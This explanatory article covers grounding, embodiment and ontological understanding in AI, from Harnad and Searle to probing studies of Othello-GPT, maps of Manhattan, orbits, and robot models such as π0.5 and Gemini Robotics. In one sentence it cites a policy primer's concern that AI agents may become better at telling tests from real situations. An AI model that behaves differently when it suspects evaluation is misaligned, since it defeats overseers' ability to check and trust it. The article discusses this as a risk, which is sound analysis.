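# Embodied and grounded understanding in AI systems and its safety risks

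## What do grounded, embodied and ontological understanding mean?

In artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, grounding is the connection between a system's internal symbols or representations and the things in the world they are about. A system is embodied if it has sensors and actuators through which it perceives and changes its physical surroundings. An ontology is the set of objects, kinds, properties and causes into which a system divides the world. Critics use all three terms when they say that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle words without understanding what the words stand for.

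Companies are now trying to give AI systems the understanding they lack. Some build world models, which are learned models that represent the state of an environment and predict how it will change, usually given an action. Others build vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take images and an instruction in words and output robot movements. People disagree about whether success would make AI safer, partly because "understanding" can mean several different things.

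The owner of a household robot might say, "Bring me the kettle, but careful, it's hot." The robot runs on a language model that has learned from many sentences containing the word "hot". Theories of understanding differ on what else the robot would need to understand the word.

### The symbol grounding problem

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which addressed the AI of his day. In those systems, a program combined tokens using rules based only on the tokens' shapes. The tokens could be read as statements about horses or chess moves, but people supplied that meaning. Harnad asked how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

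Harnad imagined a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. If the learner already speaks another language, the task is very hard but perhaps possible, since cryptologists do something like it with ancient languages and secret codes by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. For a learner with no language at all, every entry leads only to more meaningless marks, and Harnad thought that nobody could get off this "merry-go-round". A purely symbolic program is in the same position. Under "hot" it finds "having a high temperature", under "temperature" it finds "degree of heat", and under "heat" it finds "the quality of being hot".

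Harnad paired the dictionary example with an older argument, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself following rules for answering Chinese characters with other Chinese characters, so well that his replies passed for a native speaker's. He would be doing everything a computer does without understanding any of the Chinese, so he concluded that the computer does not understand it either. A familiar objection is to put the computer in a robot. Searle replied, as *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts, that the computer inside the robot is still in the position of the man in the room. On this view, cameras and microphones supply "just more Chinese", a phrase that appears in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), and a thermal sensor would only give the kitchen robot more symbols to manipulate.

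Harnad was more hopeful, although he too rejected the idea that a finished symbol system needs only a camera plugged into it. He proposed building the system from the bottom up, starting with "iconic" representations. These are analogue copies of sensory input that let the system tell two inputs apart. The robot could compare two thermal readings, for example, and find that the kettle is warmer than the cup. From iconic representations the system derives "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from similar things. These let it identify what it senses, so the robot could recognise that the kettle is hot. The simplest words name such categories, and other words come from combining them. The robot could then learn "scalding" from a definition alone, provided that the words in the definition were already grounded. In a blog post, *Vector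 Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) wrote that about 1,000 directly grounded words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary.

Language models revived the argument. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages without seeing the things they write about, then cuts the cable and answers them both. Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked about something concrete, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and they retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. Without its prediction about behaviour, the argument is only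 about meaning, and good answers cannot refute it.

### Five kinds of grounding

Language models turn each word or piece of a word into a vector, a long list of numbers, rather than a symbol in Harnad's sense. Training adjusts the numbers so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether vectors escape the merry-go-round any better than symbols do. They find that researchers use "grounding" for five different relations. Here is how each applies to the robot's word "hot".

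| Kind of grounding | What it connects | The robot's word "hot" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing in the world that it is about | An internal state is about the temperature of this kettle, and is wrong if the kettle is cold |
| Sensorimotor | A representation and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Hot" has links to thermal images and to the movement of drawing back a gripper |
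| Relational | A word and other words | "Hot" has links to "cold", "boil" and "burn" |
| Communicative | The ways in which two speakers use a word | Owner and robot settle whether "hot" means too hot to touch or hot enough for tea |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of knowledge | The robot looks up the temperature at which water scalds |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects words to the world. Sensorimotor grounding, they say, links "hot" to a thermal image but doesn't explain why that image is about heat. A web of related words could be perfectly coherent and still fit a world other than ours. Speakers can adjust their usage to each other only if their words already mean something. The question about the dictionary also applies to a database. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts this part of the analysis but holds that the problem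 remains unsolved.

The final version of the paper appeared in 2026, and Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised its answer in a post for the Brains Blog. A state inside a system refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and if evolution, learning or training favoured the state because it carries that information. Steam on a kitchen window carries information about the kettle, but it represents nothing because no such process put it there. A state whose function is to track the kettle's temperature can be mistaken, and this possibility of error is part of what makes it a representation.

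On this account, a system does not need a body. Text carries information about the world because its writers live in it. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts still refer to it through other people's testimony. The second condition is met through fine-tuning, the further training in which people rank a chatbot's answers, partly by whether they are true. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because of how the world is. The argument is more tentative for models that have only learned to predict text, where it relies on special cases such as models trained on lists of board-game moves.

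Adding a body does not guarantee reference either. SayCan, a 2022 robotics project, used a language model to split a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, which other components then carried out. The language model learned nothing from the robot's successes and failures. If the kitchen robot were built this way, it could drop the kettle repeatedly and its language model's state for "hot" would not change. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point with an imaginary implant, the "sensorigraph", which records everything that millions of people perceive and do over a lifetime. A model that learned to predict these recordings would have a word for "hot" with very rich links to sensation, but the recordings would still be second-hand, as text is.

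The 2026 post adds a qualification for newer robots. VLA models such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language, joint positions and movements together, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some of the models' internal states persist because they help the system choose successful actions. A body can therefore contribute to grounding when what happens to it shapes the model.

Harnad rejected Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument in 2023, though he admitted he had only skimmed the preprint. He replied that words can get their meaning from other words, but that some words must be connected directly to the things they refer to, through the capacity to recognise and manipulate those things. He thought a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at" making this connection. A text-only chatbot with the right fine-tuning may already refer to heat on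 Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, but on Harnad's it cannot do so until it can pick out a hot kettle from a cold one.

The two conditions may be too easy to meet. In a comment under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak asked what separates a language model from a PID controller, a feedback device of the kind that holds an oven at a set temperature, since designers also choose its internal states to guide successful behaviour. The same question applies to the kettle's cut-off switch. The objection is weaker than it might be, because the two philosophers expressly do not claim that a system with meaningful internal states understands, knows or has a mind. But it does suggest that even if language models have referential grounding, an engineer can infer little from it about how a robot will behave near boiling water. The capacity that Harnad describes is a better guide, and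 the engineer can test for it.

### Intelligence from the body up

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that a robot needed symbols, so he had little interest in how a program's symbols get their meaning. In the traditional design, sensors feed a central model of the world, a planner reasons over the model, and motors carry out the plan. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) instead divided the robot into "activity producers" that run in parallel and communicate little with each other. Each deals directly with the world through perception and action. He reported that robots built this way operated without supervision in ordinary offices.

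A kitchen robot in this style might have one layer that pulls the gripper back from any surface above 50 °C, another that steers around obstacles, and another that approaches kettles. It would avoid the burn even though no part of it contained a statement that the kettle is hot. Brooks objected to explicit goals inside the machine and to the traditional demand for an objective model that tracks every individual thing, but he allowed for "partial models of the world". Some readers thought he rejected internal representation altogether, a criticism he called invalid in a later passage that *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes.

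So a robot can be quite competent if it has the right reflexes for its surroundings. It is harder to see how reflexes alone would enable it to recognize that a kettle near the edge of the table will be within reach of a child who comes home in ten minutes. The robot would have to predict something about a child who isn't there yet, and developers of world models are trying to build systems that can make predictions.

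Brooks also wanted mobile robots to be the foundation of AI research. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni replied that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for that purpose and proposed software environments, such as operating systems and databases, as a cheaper place to study complete agents. Many current AI agents work in such environments, where they run code and use other programs. They can move money or delete files without a body, so embodiment is a narrower idea than action.

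### Ontological understanding

A robot could have excellent sensors and reflexes and still do a poor job of dividing a kitchen into objects. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, addresses this problem in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He uses "registration" for the way a person or system takes the world to consist of objects with properties and relations. In his view, the world does not come already divided into objects, and early AI went wrong partly by assuming that it did.

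A kettle's handle, body, lid, water and electric base can count as one thing or as five. A robot that represents them as one object with one temperature might refuse to touch a cool handle. It might also record the kettle as safe because the handle is cool, then hold the scalding lid out to its owner. Adding thermometers won't fix this if the robot can record only one temperature for the whole kettle.

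Smith also requires the system to hold its representations answerable to the world. It must be able to distinguish its picture of the kettle from the kettle itself, and must correct the picture when the two don't match. Suppose the robot's memory from an hour ago records the kettle as cold, but steam is now coming out of the spout. An ordinary program can overwrite the old entry with a new reading, but Smith wants a system to which it matters that the entry was false. He calls this capacity "judgment" and contrasts it with "reckoning", the calculation that computers already excel at. He did not think the machine learning of 2019 had got beyond reckoning.

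Smith's standard demands much more than the two conditions for reference. A state can misrepresent the kettle, in Coelho Mollo and Millière's sense, even if the system does nothing about it and its developers have to correct the error. Smith's standard is also very hard to test, since a robot might recheck the kettle only because a programmer told it to, though the rechecking would be useful in practice either way.

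How a machine divides up the world matters in practice because people give instructions in their own categories. "Don't let the baby near anything hot" is no use to a robot that has no category for babies, or that groups them with other small moving objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that what AI systems represent is partly or even fully "alien", because a model may track whatever features help with prediction, reward or control, and those need not match human concepts. Such a machine could be well grounded by every other measure and still misunderstand what its owner meant.

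### Mary's room

The case for world models often draws on another thought experiment. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, opens with the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary. She is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour. Jackson held that she learns something new when she leaves the room and sees colour for the first time. Tran asks the reader to imagine that Mary is a language model. More text can only give the model more of the knowledge that Mary had in the room. On the view Tran describes, it would need an internal representation of reality, with a sense of physics, space, and cause and effect, to gain what Mary gains when she leaves.

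The story does not support that conclusion. Jackson argued that the physical facts leave out something about conscious experience. Mary has all the physical facts by stipulation, so she could already predict, from inside the room, what light will do and how people will respond to it. She does not know what it is like to see blue. A model of physics, space and causation would not teach her that, because it would contain only facts she already has. If language models really were like Mary, they would therefore have no use for a world model.

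Tran's better point, which does not depend on Mary, is that a language model can learn only what people have written about colour, which is less than what they know. Probably very few people have written down how the water in a half-full kettle pulls at the wrist when someone carries it around a corner. Sensors and practice could supply such information. How much of it text leaves out, and how much that matters, are empirical questions.

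In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me*, Harnad (2023) separates ability from feeling. He says Mary's words have some grounding that ChatGPT's lack, because she can see, if only in shades of grey. Colour vision would give her both the ability to tell red from green without help and the feeling of seeing them. Similarly, a model with no sensors can state that steel at 90 °C burns skin, and with a thermometer it could establish that this kettle is at 90 °C. Neither step requires the machine to feel heat. Harnad believes that understanding depends on feeling as well as know-how, and he may be right. The robot's owner can still find out whether the machine predicts a burn and keeps the kettle upright without settling that question.

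### Knowing about the world and acting on it

Predicting physical events and acting on them are separate abilities, and a machine can have one without the other. A world model on a distant server might predict where the water will go when a kettle tips, but have no means of tipping or catching the kettle. Brooks's robots moved around offices with hardly any model of them. Newer systems increasingly combine these abilities. A VLA model turns camera images into movement, and a robot can use a world model to compare possible movements before making one.

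Better knowledge affects safety because it improves plans of every kind. A robot that predicts that the kettle will fall towards a child can take another route if its goals give some weight to the child's safety, but predicting the fall doesn't give it those goals. A person who wanted to scald somebody could use the same prediction. Tran's larger-scale examples include states that could use simulation to develop advanced weapons with less physical testing, and AI agents that become better at distinguishing tests from real situations. None of these risks requires the AI system to have a body.

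The ability to act changes the consequences of a plan or a mistake. If a chatbot wrongly says that a kettle is cold, its user can touch the kettle to check, or ignore the answer. If a robot makes the same error while pouring, the water may scald someone before anyone can check. A body also lets a machine prevent injuries in ways that text cannot, such as by catching the kettle or standing between it and a child. More knowledge might make such a robot less clumsy and so reduce accidents, which are the main danger from an ignorant robot. But it would also make the robot more effective at whatever it was trying to do, so a knowledgeable robot with the wrong goal could do harm deliberately.

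## Do language models already have some grounding?

People who worry that grounding will make AI more dangerous assume that current language models lack it. Researchers have tested that assumption by training neural networks on text, or on simpler strings of symbols, and looking inside them for a model of whatever produced the symbols.

Most of these experiments use a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. If the network keeps track of something in the world, its activations should contain information about it.

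### Reading and editing a board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and they flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. The training data represented each move as one of 60 arbitrary tokens and did not describe the rules or the board. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because a version trained without any games that opened with C5 made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

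To find out whether the network tracked the discs, Li and colleagues used probes, which are small separate models that learn to predict some fact from a network's activations. Here, the probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. A simple linear probe was wrong about more than 20% of squares, while a slightly more complex one was wrong about only 1.7%. The more complex kind was wrong about 26% of squares when the network had random weights, so the information came from the network's training.

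An accurate probe shows that activations contain information about the board, but the network may not use it. Researchers train the probe with the right answers, so it can learn to compute a fact that the network never computes. Even if the network computes the fact, its output may not depend on it. For example, a probe might show that a kitchen robot's activations distinguish hot kettles from cold ones, even though the part that controls the gripper does not use that information.

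Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal board to predict moves. Partway through the computation, they changed the activations so that the probe read one square differently, such as black instead of white, but left the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. Across 1,000 positions from legal play, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contained those boards, so the network was not just recalling familiar positions.

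*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed why the linear probe had failed. The probe had been trained to label discs as black or white, but Othello-GPT records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99.6% accurate, and adding a single vector to the activations changed a disc's recorded owner as effectively as the earlier, more elaborate edits. A failed probe is therefore also weak evidence, since the information may be there in a form that the researchers did not think to look for.

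Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in a game, the network often arrived at the legal moves before the layer where the whole board could be read correctly. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions, so it probably had more than one way of finding a legal move. An intervention can therefore show that a representation matters without showing that it explains everything the network does.

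Othello-GPT was a small, purpose-built network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board as well as how to play.

### Places and dates

Linear probes can predict real-world locations and dates from a language model's activations, with varying accuracy. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, people, artworks and news headlines. They then trained probes on the models' activations to predict the latitude and longitude of each place and the date associated with each person, artwork or headline. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the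 average. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. It was only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might store only which country each place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. To check, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position was. The error was 7% in the ordinary test and 16% for the left-out countries, while random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put places in the left-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself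 had learned the geography.

In the smallest Llama 2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark also fixed the value of a single neuron that tracked when songs, films and books came out, and the model's prediction of the decade changed. This is good evidence that the model uses some information about time. But a list of coordinates and dates is not a model of how anything changes, and Gurnee and Tegmark only conjectured that these representations feed into a fuller causal model.

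### Good directions and bad maps

Finding a route requires knowing how places connect. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned records of Manhattan taxi rides into lists of directions. Each list gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns, such as "N" or "SW", through a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on three versions of the data: the shortest route for each ride, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and random walks.

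All three networks looked competent. They produced valid routes for at least 96% of new trips, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then devised a harder test. If two different routes bring a taxi to the same intersection with the same destination, the driver has the same options either way, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The networks often failed this test. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They also reconstructed a map from true routes with errors added at the network's error rate, and it was much closer to Manhattan. They took this as a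 sign that occasional errors did not explain the network's distorted map.

When Vafa and colleagues introduced detours by replacing an average of 10% of turns with random legal ones, the share of the shortest-path network's routes that were valid fell from 99% to 8%.

But the network may produce a bad route either because its map is wrong or because it has lost track of its position on a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and found a good map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to encode a different intersection, one turn from the destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network chose the correct final turn from the new position more than half the time. The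 map also included the streets. When they inserted an intersection into the activations and supplied a turn, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets.

The random-walk network lost track of the taxi's position because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but impossible where the taxi is. This happened mostly in situations that were rare in training, such as when a taxi was still far from its destination after 60 turns. The trips used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 turns from the destination, compared with about 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share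 of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the test with two routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69 out of 1, so the repair was only partial. The work is a preprint from September 2026, and other groups have had little time to check it.

The correction applies only to the network trained on random walks. In the table below, the first three columns of results come from Vafa and colleagues. The last column gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read with at least 90% accuracy.

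| Training routes | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Score on the two-route test | Readable intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 8% | 0.10 | 12.7% |
| Shortest paths with altered street lengths | 96% | 3% | 0.05 | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 0.50 | 99.6% |

The networks trained on efficient routes never acquired much of a map, yet without detours they gave directions about as well as the network that did. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their tests to two of Li and colleagues' Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games did not treat different openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and detours immediately ruined its play. Random moves reach odd positions that skilled players avoid. People also write with a purpose, so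 language models may have similar gaps in situations that text seldom describes.

There is some direct evidence of incoherence in language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when both left the same arrangements open. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result may not hold for newer models.

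Other training methods may produce better maps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, a probe recovered 94.8% of street connections from a network trained this way and 81.9% from an ordinary network of the same size.

### Orbits without gravity

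Planets provide a test in which good predictions are possible without the underlying law. Johannes Kepler predicted their positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the distance *r* between them and a constant *G*:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, supplying the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. A few examples should have been enough if the network already represented masses and distances, but its force predictions were poor.

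Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none resembled Newton's law. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

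The edits to Othello-GPT showed that it used its internal board representation for the task it had learned. Vafa and colleagues ran a more demanding test, which was whether a network could apply the same knowledge to a new task. They also tried this with Othello, by training a network further to output the whole board. It often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. They inferred that the network recovered just enough of the board to choose a legal move.

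Beckmann and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the random-walk taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. But that network also has a good map, and the shortcut makes it more reliable, because if it confuses two intersections with the same exits, its next turn is still legal. Grouping situations by the available moves is therefore not evidence that a network lacks a more detailed model.

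*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the orbit result, based on how the data was presented by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. The network therefore had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together in space, and it learned this badly. The best linear reading of position from its token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Newton's law depends on distance, so a network that represented position this poorly could hardly have found it.

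Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. They report that when they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of force. The restriction makes sense because, under Newton's laws, the current and previous positions determine the next one over a short enough interval. So a transformer can learn something like Newtonian mechanics from sequences of positions, but these researchers already knew what kind of law they wanted it to find. An engineer who saw only a network's prediction accuracy could not tell whether it had learned Kepler's method or Newton's.

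### Words for smells and movements

Unlike Othello, Manhattan's streets and idealised orbits, most things people talk about don't have exact rules. For everyday concepts, researchers can compare a model's answers with people's. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does this for about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms (829 participants) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 participants). They cover qualities such as how pleasant a thing is, how strongly people experience it through smell, and how much they use their hands or feet when dealing with it. According to PolyU, the Hong Kong university whose researchers led the study, the models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini.

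The models' ratings were most similar to people's on the non-sensorimotor measures, less similar for the senses, and only minimally similar for movement. A model might therefore rate the familiarity of a kettle much as people do, but differ from them on how much of the body they use to lift and pour it. This is roughly what one would expect from a system with strong links between words and weak links to sensation and action.

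Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on dimensions related to vision than models trained on text alone. The two groups of models also tend to differ in size and in their other training data, so images may not explain all of the difference. But the improvement came where images would be expected to help, which suggests that different kinds of data supply different kinds of grounding. Training on data from robots might similarly bring models closer to people on dimensions related to movement.

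A rating is only a verbal answer, so a model could learn from text to rate the use of hands exactly as people do without becoming any better at lifting a kettle. Agreement with people's ratings also does not show that a model will use the same knowledge when it plans an action, just as a successful probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe finds.

### Partial grounding and harm

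These experiments suggest that grounding comes in degrees and kinds. The risks may too, in which case developers could not treat the first grounded system as the point where new risks begin. A text-trained model may already contain enough information about places, dates and people to help with a harmful plan that needs no physical skill. Training on robot data would probably add most about movement and touch, where text is weakest, so it would mainly affect what the system could do with a body.

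A system's poor understanding is therefore a weak reason to expect it to be harmless, because it does little to prevent misuse in familiar conditions and leads to accidents in unfamiliar ones. The shortest-path network has hardly any map of Manhattan, but it could direct a getaway driver almost as well as an ambulance driver if all the roads were open. If a road was closed, a vehicle following the network's directions might try to turn where there was no street, because the network lacks a map.

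Developers can test for the knowledge that safety depends on. Suppose a company says its household robot tracks where the children are. A probe could show that the information is present. The company should also be able to edit the robot's activations to place a child beside the stove, and show that the arm slows down. It should then repeat the test after the robot has worked for hours in a crowded kitchen, because the random-walk taxi network had a good map but failed to track its location on long, unusual journeys.

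## How are machines being taught about the physical world, and how well do they learn?

Developers teach machines about the physical world in two main ways. One is to train a model to copy people steering a robot by remote control, which is how most VLA models learn. The other is to train a model to predict what will happen next, which produces a world model. A separate program then has to use those predictions to choose actions.

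Robot makers are interested in both because conventional robots can do little. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots run pre-programmed or remotely controlled sequences for narrow, repetitive tasks, and that moving a skill from one robot body to another is very hard.

### Turning movements into tokens

A VLA model starts out as a vision-language model, a transformer that has learned from images and text on the web and can answer questions about a photograph. Developers then collect demonstrations in which a person operates a robot remotely, for example to put a kettle on a counter, while the system records the camera images, joint positions and movements. Each recording is paired with an instruction, such as "put the kettle on the counter".

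Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible. If *o* is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors record, *ℓ* is the instruction and *a* is the movement the person made, training maximises the average of

log *π*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

where *π* is the probability that the model gives to the movement. The formula contains no term for what happens afterwards, such as whether the kettle tipped over. The model learns to be careful only to the extent that its demonstrators were careful.

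A language model outputs tokens, so developers need to represent a robot's movements as tokens. Suppose the gripper can move up to 5 cm left or right in one step. Dividing this 10 cm range into 256 equal bins makes each bin about 0.4 mm wide. A movement of 2 cm to the right falls into bin 179, counting from zero, and the model outputs the token for that bin. The robot's software converts the token back into a movement, using the middle of the bin, which is 2.01 cm to the right. The error of about 0.1 mm is too small to matter when making tea. The model needs more tokens for the other directions, the rotation of the wrist and the opening of the gripper.

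This simple scheme becomes slow on a complicated robot. The household robots in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) need 18 or 19 numbers to describe a movement and receive new targets 50 times a second. At one token per number, the model would have to produce at least 900 tokens a second.

The bins may also hide how movements relate to each other, as they did with planetary positions in the orbit experiments. A robot model with 256 bins has an easier task, but nothing in the tokens marks bin 179 as next to bin 180.

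### How π0.5 moves a robot

π0.5 is a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, a US robotics company. Its developers used tokens for the first stage of training because models learn faster that way, along with a method that compresses a stretch of movement into fewer tokens. In the second stage they added an "action expert", a smaller set of weights that outputs continuous numbers and can do so quickly enough to control a robot in real time.

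The action expert uses a technique called flow matching. During training, the system mixes a demonstrated movement *a* with random noise *ω*:

*a*′ = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*

When *τ* is 0, the mixture is all noise, and when *τ* is 1, it is the demonstrated movement. The network learns to estimate the difference between the noise and the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts from new noise and removes it in ten steps. Suppose the right movement is 6 cm and the random starting value is 2 cm. If the network correctly estimates the difference as 4 cm, ten steps of 0.4 cm bring the value to 6 cm. π0.5 does this for a chunk of upcoming movements at once.

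Before it moves, π0.5 writes itself a short instruction. Given the command "clean the bedroom", it might produce the subtask "pick up the pillow", and the action expert then carries out the subtask. Black and colleagues write the two steps as a product:

*π*(*a*, *s* | *o*, *ℓ*) = *π*(*a* | *o*, *s*) × *π*(*s* | *o*, *ℓ*)

Here *s* is the subtask, and the original command *ℓ* does not appear in the term for the movement. If the owner says, "Bring me the kettle, but careful, it's hot," and the model writes the subtask "pick up the kettle", the warning does not reach the part that controls the arm. The arm might still move cautiously if the cameras show steam and the demonstrators took care around steaming kettles.

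π0.5 sends its targets straight to simple motor controllers, with no separate planning of the arm's path and no collision detection, so there is little else to catch a mistake. A commercial robot could add both safeguards.

Google DeepMind divides the work of controlling a robot between two models. According to Parada, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 talks to people, plans the steps of a task and tracks progress, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model called Gemini Robotics 2 turns each step into movement. SayCan divided the work similarly, but the newer reasoning model observes the room as the robot works and can try again when a step fails.

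### Scarce data

Language models can train on the enormous amount of text people have already written, but someone has to operate a robot to produce the demonstrations it learns from. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, predicts that robots will not produce data on the scale of the internet in the foreseeable future.

Black and colleagues trained a model partly on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from sources such as robot arms fixed to surfaces in other homes, laboratory robots, and captioned images and questions from the web. For the second stage, people also talked a robot through chores one subtask at a time, and the model learned to choose subtasks from their instructions. The developers kept only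 successful recordings below a certain length for this stage, which removed fumbled attempts but may also have removed some slow, careful ones.

Black and colleagues tested what each data source contributed by training versions of the model without it. Performance on chores fell considerably when they left out either set of data from other robots. Leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference to the chores, but the robot became much worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from its robot data. The model can apparently learn to recognise an object, such as a whisk, from captioned pictures even if its robot data doesn't include one.

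The variety of training data matters as well as the quantity. Black and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from between 3 and 104 locations, keeping the number of different training samples the same. Versions trained on more locations generally did better in unfamiliar rooms. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* goes further and argues that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise, and that a better architecture only helps the system approach that limit. The π0.5 experiment supports the claim that diversity matters, but the rest of the argument looks too strong. In the orbit experiments, researchers brought a transformer much closer to Newtonian mechanics without giving it a wider variety of planets.

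### In homes and factories

Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. They report that it succeeded consistently and that its performance in mock rooms predicted its performance in real ones well. It could also clean a whole kitchen or bedroom in 10 to 15 minutes.

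The scores roughly measure the percentage of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earns about 50%. This measures progress reasonably well but safety poorly, because a cup the robot leaves on the counter counts the same as one it smashes on the floor.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, can control a whole humanoid robot. Parada describes one that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and carries it to a bin on a low shelf. XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów* reports that in the company's tests, robots succeeded 92% of the time at tasks such as unscrewing a light bulb, but still had trouble tying a rubbish bag or sealing a ziplock bag. The company's launch video shows a robot tying a rubbish bag, which is good evidence that it can do so at least once. However, Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2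 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that the model had been trained specifically for every task in the video.

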